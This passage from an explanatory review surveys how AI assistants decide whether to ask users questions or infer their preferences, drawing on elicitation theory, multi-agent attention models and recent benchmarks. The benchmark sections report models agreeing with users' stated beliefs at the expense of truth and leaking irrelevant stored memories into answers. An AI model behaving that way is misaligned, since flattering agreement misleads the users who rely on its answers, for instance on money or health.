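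Chajewska and her co-authors instead start with a belief about the new patient's preferences, based on those of earlier patients. Their program finds the best plan under that belief and estimates how much the patient would lose, on average, if it recommended the plan immediately. If the expected loss is below a set limit, it stops. Otherwise it asks the standard-gamble question with the highest value of information, updates its belief and repeats the process. It can move to a different outcome after every answer, without first finding an exact value for the current one.

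The researchers tested this on preferences that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study. They used four-fifths of the women to form the starting belief and treated the rest as new patients. The average number of questions was 2.3 to 3.9, depending on the mother's age, with a looser limit on the expected loss, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter one. The questions were fairly easy because the gambles were usually far from the point where the woman would have found it hard to choose.

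The average loss under the looser limit was 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, but the largest was 0.28, for a woman whom the program stopped questioning far too early. The stricter limit cut the largest loss to 0.087. A developer who cares about the worst-served patients has good reason to accept a few more questions. The results may be too favourable, since the answers came from stored preferences rather than from live patients, who can get tired or contradict themselves.

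### Planning several questions ahead

Chajewska and colleagues' program looks only one question ahead. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats the whole conversation as a planning problem. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of making decisions in sequence when part of the situation is hidden, in this case what the user wants.) At each step, the assistant can ask a question, which carries a penalty and may get a wrong answer, or make a recommendation, which ends the conversation. The value of a question includes the value of the best questions that could follow it.

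One of Boutilier's examples has six outcomes, which can be pictured as a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, but the assistant doesn't know which two. The other four are worth about 0.05 each. The assistant can choose a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75, or an option that leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. That option is worth about 0.95 if the assistant picks the right pair.

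If the assistant asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it, two pairs could still be the liked pair. Betting on one of them is worth 0.95 if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, because the two pairs share an outcome. The average is 0.725, which is less than the 0.75 the safe outcome is worth. If the user doesn't like the outcome, four pairs remain and betting is even worse. No single answer would change the recommendation, so a program that looks one step ahead asks nothing and chooses the safe outcome.

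However, two or three reliable answers are always enough to identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95. Each question carries a penalty of 0.02 in this example, so the net gain from asking is at least 0.14. An assistant using information gain would also have asked the first question, since it provides 0.92 bits.

Even for a small problem with four outcomes, Boutilier's program needed over three hours of preparation on a computer of the time, although it could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. It had to approximate the value of future questions, which sometimes made it repeat questions or ask nonsensical ones. Boutilier called the results preliminary. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991) instead approximates the value of many tests together, using the statistical properties of large samples. That seems better suited to a long series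 of medical tests than to a chat in which the user will answer three questions.

### Guarding against the worst case

These methods all need probabilities for what the user might want. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, choose a recommendation without them by using minimax regret. The *regret* of a decision is how much worse it is for the user than the best decision. *Minimax regret* means choosing the decision whose largest possible regret, given everything the user has said so far, is smallest.

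In the savings example, the share fund could leave the user with a regret of $3,000 if they need the money soon. The savings account could leave them with a regret of $1,000 from missing the fund's gains. Minimax regret therefore favours the savings account. If the assistant could split the money, it would put a quarter into the fund, which limits the regret to $750 either way.

This protects users when the assistant's probabilities are badly wrong, but it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. If only 1% of users needed the money soon, minimax regret would still favour the savings account, and the other 99% would each miss out on $1,000.

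Wang and Boutilier compare ways of choosing questions to reduce the largest possible regret. The most cautious way judges each question by its least helpful answer. For example, a yes to "Is it for your own retirement?" would settle the choice, but after a no the money could still be for the grandchild or for the house, and the largest regret would still be $1,000. This method therefore gives the question no value, and if every available question is like this, the assistant stops asking. The most successful method in their tests weights the improvement from each answer by the probability of hearing it. It uses probabilities only to choose questions, so a poor estimate mostly wastes a question and doesn't remove the protection against the worst case.

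### How language models choose questions

The older methods need someone to list the possible outcomes or attributes in advance. Language models can propose these themselves, and they can also ask and understand questions in ordinary language. Li and colleagues' approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), tells the model to ask the most informative question it can, given the answers so far, and later to predict what the user would choose. The model doesn't calculate the information gain of its questions.

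The researchers tested three kinds of question. In example-labelling, the model makes up an example and asks the user to judge it, such as whether they would read a particular article about fusion cooking. Yes-or-no questions can be more general, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health. Open questions, such as what the user does in their free time and why, can draw out the most information but may be vague or hard to answer.

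The study had 388 participants, in groups of 19 to 31. For some participants, GPT-4 spent up to five minutes learning which articles they would read, when they thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what they thought a valid email address looked like. It then predicted their answers to new cases. Other participants instead wrote a description of their preferences or, in the article task, labelled existing examples.

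All three kinds of question produced better predictions than having no information about the user, although for email addresses only the improvement from example-labelling was statistically significant. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three areas, but the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. For email addresses, written descriptions made predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

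Participants rated mental demand from 1 to 7, and generally found the questions no more demanding than writing a description. Labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions tended to be easier. This is some support for asking, but the participants were paid to answer and had no other task for the questions to interrupt.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combines GPT-4 with the kind of calculation that GATE leaves out. In its system, OPEN, GPT-4 first lists ten features that might affect whether someone wants to read a news article, such as whether it discusses science. A separate statistical model tracks the weights the user might give these features. It calculates the expected information gain from each of the 990 possible choices between two options with two features each, and picks the choice with the highest. GPT-4 turns that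 choice into a readable question with two sample articles, and the statistical model updates the weights after the user answers.

The researchers compared six combinations of question and prediction methods, with 39 to 48 people in each. After five minutes of questions, participants chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved most during the conversation. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open questions worked far better than paired choices, whether those came from OPEN or GPT-4, so OPEN's advantage depended on its statistical model as well as its questions. The wording also mattered, as participants who had to interpret the feature lists themselves gave much less useful answers, and one reported being "thoroughly confused". Ratings of mental demand were similar for all the methods.

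Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the features by importance, and found that these rankings predicted their choices poorly. This is a reason to offer people choices as well as asking them to describe what they want. OPEN's fixed list of features is a weakness, because the system would never ask about anything important that GPT-4 left off the list at the start. An omission hardly matters for news articles, but a medical assistant that left out current medicines could ask ten efficient questions about a patient's preferences and still recommend something dangerous.

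In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023), GPT-4 instead writes eight yes-or-no questions each turn for the program to choose from. For each question, GPT-4 judges which answer would fit each product in a list. The program then asks the question that would leave the least entropy on average.

The test used 150 shopping tasks, each with ten products of the same type, such as phone cases, one of which was the right one. Identifying one of ten equally likely products takes 3.3 bits of information, so even perfect yes-or-no questions would sometimes need four turns. The program found the right product more often after three questions than GPT-4 did after four questions it chose itself. GPT-4 also played the customer, so the test had no human participants and did not measure user effort.

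The shopping task suits information gain unusually well. Any yes-or-no question that divides the ten products raises the chance of a correct guess from 10% to 20%, whether it splits them one and nine or five and five, so both splits have the same one-step value of information. Information gain is higher for the even split (1 bit against 0.47), which is the better choice if more questions will follow.

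All three tests used GPT-4, so their evidence on how well models choose questions is now mainly of historical interest. Methods have also changed. OPEN was partly a response to GATE, and participants who answered GPT-4's unaided open questions complained of repetition. More recent systems, including those of Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, rank questions by their value to the decision minus a penalty for asking, rather than by information gain alone.

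### Matching the question to the source of uncertainty

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* that an assistant should respond differently in two cases where it assigns the same probability to a preference. In the first, it is 60% sure that a user wants the blinds closed because it has watched the user close them on 60 afternoons out of 100. In the second, it is 60% sure because it has just met the user and knows only that 60% of people close them.

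Their examples involve a home assistant. If its prediction comes mostly from other people's habits, it should ask about the user's general preference, such as whether they usually want the blinds closed when the sun reaches their desk. If it knows the general preference but not the present situation, it should ask about the situation, such as whether the user is working at the screen. If the problem is a faulty sensor, waiting for another reading may be better than interrupting the user.

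If the user's choices really vary, asking more about what they usually prefer won't make the prediction more certain. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant could then choose the option that is easiest to reverse and ask only when the consequences are substantial.

The same distinctions could help with the savings request. An assistant that knows only the user's age should ask about their plans and their attitude to risk. If it already knows from earlier conversations that the user is comfortable with shares, it should ask what this $20,000 is for. A user who has chosen shares in some years and cash in others may have no settled preference to discover, but the assistant would still need to know the date of any house purchase.

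The proposal is a vision paper without experiments, and it draws mainly on methods for predicting movement and recognizing physical activity. Those methods can learn from many sensor readings, but an assistant handling a user's savings may have seen only one or two comparable decisions. With so few examples, it is hard to tell a changeable preference from one the assistant hasn't yet learned.

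## Theory: shared attention and uncommon preferences

The calculations so far assume one assistant and one user, and judge a question by its average benefit. Wang and colleagues (2026) instead study several agents that share one person's attention, so a question from one agent can delay the others. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study a tool that serves many users with different preferences, and show that the policy with the best average result can fail the same minority every time.

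### Searching before asking

In Wang and colleagues' model, each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search records for the information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and carry on while the question is pending. The person is free only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

Suppose an agent is searching a user's email for the date when they will need their savings. Let p be the chance that an email gives the date, and s the chance that one search finds such an email if it exists. After k failed searches,

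chance that the next search succeeds = p × s × (1 − s)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − s)^k)

If p is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. Out of 100 such users, 60 have the email, and the first search finds it for 30 of them. That leaves 70 users, of whom 30 have the email. A second search would find it for 15 of the 70, so the chance of success is now 0.21. After another failure, the chance falls to 7.5 in 55, or 0.14, because each failure makes it more likely that the user doesn't have the email.

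An agent with nothing else to do should therefore limit how many times it searches. Suppose a search uses 0.1 units, an answer takes the person 1 unit of effort, and each period of delay counts as 1 unit. If the person is free half the time, the average wait is two periods, so once the agent has sent its question, a successful search saves 3 units. The agent should keep searching while it waits, but stop after five failed searches. A sixth would have only a 0.02 chance of success, so its expected saving would be 0.07 units, less than the 0.1 units it would use.

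A search that succeeds before the agent asks would also avoid interrupting the person. If the penalty for an interruption is 1.5 units or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If the penalty is 3 units, the agent should search once before asking, and if it is 8, three times.

### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can do better by asking its question first, even when it has other useful work to do. In one example, an interruption, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1 unit, a search costs 0.1, and the person is free half the time. There is a 50% chance that the record exists, and one search always finds it if it exists. An agent that asks first will search only if the person turns out to be busy. The expected costs are as follows.

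| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Suppose the savings agent still has to compare interest rates. If it asks first and the user is free, it can compare the rates while the user answers and finish in one period. If it searches first, it has to delay the comparison, so it needs at least two periods even if the search succeeds. An agent that has already compared the rates loses nothing by searching and might spare the user a question.

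The difference of 0.05 units is tiny, and in this example the extra work changes the agent's best first step only if the chance that the record exists is between 42% and 52.5%. With or without the extra work, the agent should ask first below that range and search first above it. But when the researchers let agents search repeatedly, in at least 88% of the settings they tried, an extra period of work raised the average number of questions the person had to answer.

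Letting an agent withdraw a question can also increase how often the person has to answer. In the example with one period of other work, an agent that must stop searching once it asks will search first, and the person answers half the time. An agent that can withdraw its question asks immediately, and the person answers 75% of the time, but the total cost is lower. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an assistant uses someone's attention.

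### Why agents can't be ranked one at a time

When several agents have questions for the same person, someone has to decide which question the person answers first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own urgency and the chance of finding its answer elsewhere always gives the best order, because the right order can depend on which other questions are waiting.

The proof uses three tasks, which could be savings, insurance and a holiday that agents are handling for one user. Each period of delay loses the user 4 units on the savings, 1 on the insurance and 0.5 on the holiday. A search has a 75% chance of finding the missing information for the savings, a 10% chance for the insurance and no chance for the holiday. The user can answer one question per period.

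With only the savings and insurance agents, the user should answer the savings question first, for a total expected cost of 6.10 units against 6.14 for the other order. Adding the holiday agent reverses this, with an expected cost of 7.65 for savings first and 7.36 for insurance first. If the user answers the savings question first, there is a 90% chance that the insurance agent's search fails and the holiday question has to wait behind another question. If the user answers the insurance question first, the savings agent will probably find its answer in the meantime, which frees the user for the holiday question.

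Such reversals are rare. The researchers checked 3,942 random sets of three tasks, and adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of them. A simple score may therefore be good enough in practice, even though it can't be perfect.

### What coordination saves

Finding the best plan for many agents takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut. Their policy solves the problem exactly for each pair of tasks, calculates how much the two delay each other by sharing the person, and adds up these delays. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for answers, the person is free half the time, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 units for one agent and 1 unit for the other. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a penalty of 2 units.

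The researchers tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible on average, and 1.87% above at worst. On average, its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

Most of that saving comes from each agent weighing searching against asking, not from coordination between agents. A policy that did this for each agent as if it had the person to itself was on average only 1.24% above the lowest cost. Accounting for the fact that the agents share the person saved a further 1.1%. In a separate set of simulations, that benefit grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone with three or four agents would gain much more from agents that search sensibly than from a better way of queuing their questions.

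The researchers also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, do purchasing tasks in which it had to find an unstated delivery deadline. It chose the right supplier all 640 times and recognized every document that settled the deadline. This shows that the policy can run with real agents, but the person was simulated by a script that always gave the correct answer.

The model assumes that answers and successful searches are correct, and that an agent never acts on a guess. In the savings request, a solicitor's email might give an April date for a sale that has since fallen through, and an agent following this policy would withdraw its question and act on the old date. A list of prescriptions might leave out the warfarin a patient started last week. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work add outdated records and the option of acting on a guess. For now, the results are more useful for deciding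 when to interrupt a person than for deciding when a record is reliable enough to act on.

### Filling gaps with what most people want

Guessing takes up none of the user's attention, and Park and colleagues examine who bears the cost of it. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences that the request doesn't mention. The tool asks about k of them and guesses the rest from the preferences of its users as a whole. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's score is

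score = n − k − B

The user gains a point for each preference the tool gets right and loses a point for each question. Asking about one preference gains the user at most one point on that preference, which only offsets the point lost by asking, so a question is worth asking only if the answer also improves the tool's other guesses.

It can do so because preferences are correlated. Each user belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and has a fixed probability of departing from their group's taste on any given preference. In one of the paper's examples, a tool plans trips for travellers who either are on a tight budget or want luxury. Someone who wants a cheap hotel probably wants cheap restaurants too, though they may splurge on one dinner.

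Suppose the trip involves ten choices, the groups are the same size, and users depart from their group's taste 10% of the time. Without questions, the tool gets half the choices right, for a score of 5. If it asks about one choice and guesses that the other nine match, each guess has an 82% chance of being right and the average score rises to 7.4. A second question lowers the score to 6.6 because it doesn't make the guesses more accurate on average. If the second answer agrees with the first, the tool makes the same guesses as before, and if it disagrees, the groups are equally likely again.

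The best number of questions depends on how strongly a user's preferences are correlated and how many there are. If users differed from their group's preference half the time, an answer would not help predict their other choices, so the tool should ask nothing. With 30 preferences, each answer can improve more guesses, so the tool should sometimes ask two or more questions.

Now suppose 90% of travellers want luxury and 10% are on a tight budget. The table shows the average scores, again with ten choices and a 10% chance of departing from the group's taste.

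| Policy | Luxury travellers | Budget travellers | All travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Ask about two choices | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Ask directly about budget | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Under Park and colleagues' rules, asking nothing gives the highest average. The tool plans a luxury trip for everyone, and budget travellers get what they want on only one choice in ten. The tool's beliefs are perfectly accurate, so the problem isn't prejudice or poor data. Biased beliefs about users would make the problem worse.

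The last row of the table breaks one of the paper's rules by letting the tool ask which group a user belongs to. The researchers rule this question out because a group may have no obvious name, or users may not want to reveal their finances. These are fair reasons, but many assistants could ask about a budget. With a one-point penalty for asking, the question lowers the overall average by only 0.2 and raises budget travellers' score from 1 to 8. Much of the apparent conflict between efficiency and fairness comes from limiting the tool to narrow questions.

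### Giving more weight to low scores

Park and colleagues then replace the average score with a measure of welfare that can give extra weight to users with low scores:

welfare = average of score^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ is 0, this is the ordinary average. As γ increases, improving a low score counts for more than improving a high one by the same amount. The tool may then hedge, for instance by mixing cheap and expensive choices so that nobody gets a completely unsuitable trip. A saver could similarly divide money between a share fund and a savings account, but a patient can't safely take half-doses of two medicines.

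More concern for low scores doesn't always mean the tool should ask more questions. In an example with 25 preferences, the best number of questions was 4 when γ was 2, 6 when γ was 5, and 2 when γ was 10. In the extreme case, where only the worst result matters, the tool should ask nothing because of how results are scored. Asking about everything uses up every point, and if the tool asks about less, all its guesses can be wrong, which also gives a score of zero. Asking more questions makes this more likely because it leaves fewer guesses, and a few guesses are more likely to all be wrong than many are.

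The researchers also used a dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted a person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. They varied how many of each person's answers a program revealed. The program started with the most informative answers and filled in the rest with the most likely values. Each question lowered the score by 0.3 points. The average score was highest with four questions, but the best number rose to nine when γ was 5 and to ten when γ was 10.

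Asking all ten questions gives each person a score of 10 − 3 = 7, but a program that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" every time would give each person 8, since everyone likes exactly two kinds. This weakens the case for asking all ten, because the scores would be just as equal and higher for everyone. Such a program would be useless for choosing someone's dinner, however, which shows why counting correct guesses is a poor measure when some preferences matter much more than others. The test still illustrates how the best number of questions can change with the weight given to low scores.

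### Who should set the policy

The usual argument for maximizing the average is that everyone is unusual in some ways and typical in most. Over hundreds of requests, a user might save more time by being asked fewer questions than they lose to the assistant's wrong guesses. This argument is persuasive if the wrong guesses are spread across users. Park and colleagues point out that preferences may be tied to income, race or gender, in which case the same people repeatedly get unsuitable trips, restaurants and savings plans.

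Users with unusual preferences could volunteer them, but that takes effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who decide how much to tell an AI system. People with common preferences accept the default, and those with the most unusual ones do the task themselves. People in between get the results furthest from what they want, because neither explaining themselves fully nor working alone is worth the effort. The users in this model already know what they want and how to do the task, but a patient who has never heard that warfarin and ibuprofen interact doesn't know that there is anything to volunteer.

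Castro and colleagues also find that a system that under-represents unusual preferences harms the people who hold them and barely helps anyone else, because people with common preferences would have accepted the default anyway. When everybody uses the system, training it to slightly over-represent unusual preferences can raise the average benefit.

An assistant whose policy is designed around the worst-served user would have to ask all its users about remote possibilities, because there is always somebody with more unusual preferences. Those questions would also take users' attention away from more useful ones asked by other agents.

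In health and finance, averaging across users often still favours asking, provided the average counts how much harm each mistake does. In the earlier savings example, where a wrong guess could cost $3,000, a $1 question was worth asking if at least one user in 3,000 needed the money soon. In Park and colleagues' model, budget travellers lose out even though they make up a tenth of users, because a wrong guess is no worse than a question. A developer who averaged user ratings could also underweight the harm in the savings example, since a ruined house deposit would count as one bad rating.

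The fairness argument is most needed when moderate harm keeps falling on the same people, or when the same loss hurts some users much more than others. A sensible policy would maximize the average outcome across users for small matters, but when mistakes are serious, it would limit the expected loss for any sizeable group, even if this means asking everyone an extra question.

Economists have studied a similar choice in American workplace pensions. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compares enrolling employees automatically, leaving them out unless they sign up, and requiring them to choose. Requiring a choice is best when employees want very different things and tend to procrastinate, but poor financial knowledge favours automatic enrolment. This is an objection to asking savers to choose their own investments. It applies less to asking about their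 plans, because a saver who can't judge a share fund can still say that the money is for a house in April.

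## Tests of how well models infer preferences

An assistant that correctly infers what a user wants saves the user from having to answer a question. Behaviour can also reveal preferences that people wouldn't think to mention, such as a willingness to pay extra for a direct flight. An assistant that has helped someone for years should have much more evidence of their preferences than one that asks three questions. *A Personalized Conversational Benchmark* (2025), which draws on online discussions, reports notable gains across a broad range of tasks when models can see a user's earlier conversations.

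An assistant can infer a preference instead of asking about it only if it infers accurately and is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested whether models meet both conditions.

### Inferring preferences from past choices

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models recommend flights to 624 artificial users, each with fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. After each round, the researchers tested the model's recommendations on new flights. They compared the models with the Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts by treating all possible preferences as equally likely and updates those probabilities with Bayes' theorem. On average, no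 assistant could be more accurate than this program given the same evidence.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on users' choices | 50% | 61% |
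| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models learned little from the last four choices, and extending the test from five rounds to 30 made no meaningful difference.

Training helped a good deal, and training models to copy the Bayesian Assistant worked better than training them to copy the users' actual choices, even though the Bayesian Assistant was often wrong in early rounds. This may be because the user's choice after one round often depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, so it doesn't teach a model how much it can infer from the evidence so far. The skill also carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% in a simulated web shop, although it was trained only on flights.

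*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of the same Gemma models. The version trained on users' choices held more information about those users' preferences than it used in its recommendations. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues found that asking models to rate a user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculating the best flight from the ratings, generally worked better than asking the models for a flight. An assistant may therefore make better recommendations if it first writes down its estimate of the user's preferences, which the user could also check.

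The untrained models in the table are all old now, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The results with real people will probably stay relevant for longer. The artificial users were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. When 500 people chose flights instead, the untrained models did well after a single round and then stopped improving. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to people's predictable tastes. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) note that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model can therefore achieve high average accuracy by guessing what most people want, without inferring anything about the individual user.

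The same experiment also tested whether people's behaviour reveals preferences they don't state. Participants stated their preferences before choosing, and their choices often didn't match. The choices may have revealed preferences the participants couldn't describe, but the trained models and the Bayesian Assistant predicted these choices less accurately than those of the artificial users. For many participants, then, both words and behaviour were weak guides to their preferences. One reason may be that the Bayesian Assistant adds up separate preferences for each feature. The choices of someone who wants the cheapest flight unless it takes more than eight hours would appear inconsistent under this method.

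### Long histories and changing preferences

Chat histories contain more than choices, and some of the information in them is out of date. PersonaMem, a benchmark introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), has more than 180 histories for 20 invented users whose preferences change after events in their lives. According to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026), the longest histories have 60 sessions and about a million tokens (fragments of words). PersonaMem tests whether a model can recall facts and recognize a user's latest preference. PrefEval, another 2025 benchmark, tests whether models remember preferences over several conversations.

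An assistant that remembers a preference still has to decide whether to act on it. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells the assistant that she likes savoury food, later mentions that she has been trying nearby bakeries, and later still says that she now enjoys sweet things too. Her first statement supports a savoury recommendation, her mention of the bakeries makes the preference uncertain, and her last remark replaces it.

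The researchers showed people 500 conversations of this kind in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. They then had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, write their own replies to similar conversations.

| Remembered preference | People who preferred a reply that acted on it | Models' replies that mainly acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and not contradicted | 90% | 83% |
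| Uncertain | 9% | 59% |
| Replaced by newer evidence | 6% | 52% |

When the preference was uncertain, most people wanted the assistant to ask a question, check whether the preference still held, or offer several options. Only 37% of the models' replies mainly did one of these things. GPT-5.4 had the highest share, at 62%.

The models often recognized a good reply that they failed to write. Given four replies to an uncertain case, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82% of the time. A model that guessed whenever it didn't know the answer would have to know it about 65% of the time to score that high. When the researchers told the models which approach to take, the models took it in 95% of replies. But none of five prompting methods, including giving the models an organized record of the user's preferences, consistently fixed the problem.

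These figures may exaggerate how badly the models performed. The researchers classified each reply by its main approach, so a reply that suggested a savoury snack and then asked whether the user would rather have something sweet could count as a failure. For a snack, making a suggestion and inviting a correction is a good approach. The people who judged the replies were also reading someone else's conversation, so the questions didn't interrupt them.

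### Over-personalization

An assistant can also use an accurate, up-to-date memory where it doesn't belong. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) count three faults as *over-personalization*: bringing up irrelevant personal details, giving much the same answer to different questions, and agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. They tested six models with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the models' scores for avoiding these faults by 26% to 61%.

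Better memory didn't prevent over-personalization. With GPT-4o-mini, an elaborate memory system called MEMOS scored 78 out of 100 for recalling past conversations, against 49 for a simpler system that looks up related passages. But MEMOS scored only 42 for avoiding over-personalization, against 56 for the simpler system and 83 for the model without memory. The model without memory had an advantage on this measure, since a model that knows nothing about the user can hardly bring up irrelevant details. The study also used mostly older or smaller models.

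*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models. Some of its cases check for *leakage*, in which a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. Others check whether stored beliefs make the model agree with the user when it should answer objectively. A third group checks whether the model uses helpful memories.

| Model | Leakage | Undue agreement | Failure to use helpful memories |
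|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 98% | 17% |

The researchers searched for cases that would make models fail, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. For leakage and undue agreement, they also counted a model as failing if it failed any of three attempts. A model with a 22% chance of failing each attempt would fail at least one of three 53% of the time. The memories did cause many of the failures, however. Replacing them with memories from another case cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, and removing them substantially reduced undue agreement.

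Memories about education leaked into answers to medical questions and distorted them in 61% of cases, the highest rate for any pair of subjects. Undue agreement was most common on financial questions, at 99%, but there were only four such questions, so the comparison with other subjects means little.

Undue agreement is a particular danger for an assistant that tries to satisfy preferences, because what it stores about users includes their beliefs as well. A user can decide how much risk to take with $20,000, but not whether house prices can fall. An assistant that has stored "user believes property is always safe" should not treat this as a preference to respect.

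One remedy is to show the model only memories that resemble the current request. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the strictest such filter cut leakage from 50% to zero and undue agreement from 88% to 14%, but the model then failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that keeps all the memories but groups them under headings such as health and finance. The best version reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models and slightly improved the use of helpful memories, but undue agreement stayed at around 95%. This is probably because putting a user's mistaken belief under a heading doesn't correct it.

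### Guessing from a user's identity

An assistant with little history of a user may guess their preferences from their age, gender or occupation. It first has to work out these attributes, then what people who share them want. *Conf-Profile* (2025) addresses the first step with a model that infers attributes such as age, gender, occupation and education level and gives a confidence score for each. The raw scores were so uneven that they needed recalibrating. Developers can use the recalibrated scores to keep only the more confident guesses, though this leaves more attributes blank.

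The second step, inferring what users want from who they are, is often the weaker one. Suppose 70% of retired people want low-risk savings and 40% of everyone else do. An assistant that is 90% sure a user is retired should be 67% sure that they want low risk (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4). If it then confirms that the user is retired, its confidence rises only to 70%. Even if the 70% figure is accurate, an assistant that assumes every retired user wants low-risk savings is stereotyping them and will give the other 30% unsuitable advice.

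Pulipaka and colleagues found that models were especially agreeable when a question invited them to confirm how users saw themselves, with an average failure rate of 95%. But that measures flattery more than stereotyping. To test for stereotyping directly, researchers would change only the user's age or gender, not the request or history, and check whether the recommendation changed. They would also have to decide which changes were justified, since age is a good reason to adjust a dose of medicine but doesn't reliably show that someone dislikes risk.

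### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Even an inaccurate model could save users attention if its confidence indicated which inferences to check. Any policy that uses a confidence threshold depends on this link between confidence and accuracy.

In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested models' confidence in their predictions of real people's behaviour. The models predicted whether readers of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, had liked or disliked a comment, using from 3 to 72 of each reader's earlier reactions. The researchers measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to "like" and "dislike".

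Ministral 3 8B, a small model, was right 54% of the time but 74% confident on average. Its average confidence was almost as high when it was wrong (72%) as when it was right (75%), so confidence was little help in spotting mistakes. A simple rule based on each reader's past share of likes was right 59% of the time, and always guessing "like" would have been right about 61% of the time. The 8B model was more accurate than the 3B version but also more overconfident. Longer histories made predictions more accurate but lowered confidence.

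Training on other readers' reactions raised the 8B model's accuracy to 76% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 20 percentage points to less than one. But good calibration alone isn't enough for an assistant to decide whom to ask. A model that gave every comment a 61% chance of a like would be well calibrated, yet the assistant would have no reason to question one user more than another. After training, the model was 78% confident on average when it was right and 66% when it was wrong. This difference is useful, though the model must still have made many of its mistakes with about as much confidence as its correct predictions.

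The commercial model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right 69% of the time without special training, but its standard interface doesn't provide the probabilities needed to check its confidence. Developers can ask such a model how sure it is, but the confidence it states may depend more on the model than on the case. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), recommenders' average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition, and most of the variation was between models. That study checked whether the recommended items were in the catalogue, which is a simpler question than whether the user would want them.

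The flight experiments are more encouraging. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant was often less confident in its choice when the Bayesian Assistant was unsure. The correlation between the two models' uncertainty was 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the Gemma version trained on users' choices. Both Gemma versions were still more decisive than the evidence justified.

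### From shopping to savings and medicine

Suppose a user bought the cheapest option in 18 of their last 20 purchases and now wants a phone charger. From this history, the assistant infers a 90% chance that they want the cheapest one that fits. If exchanging the wrong charger would be $3 worth of trouble, acting on the inference loses 30 cents on average. That is less than the dollar's worth of attention a question would take, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

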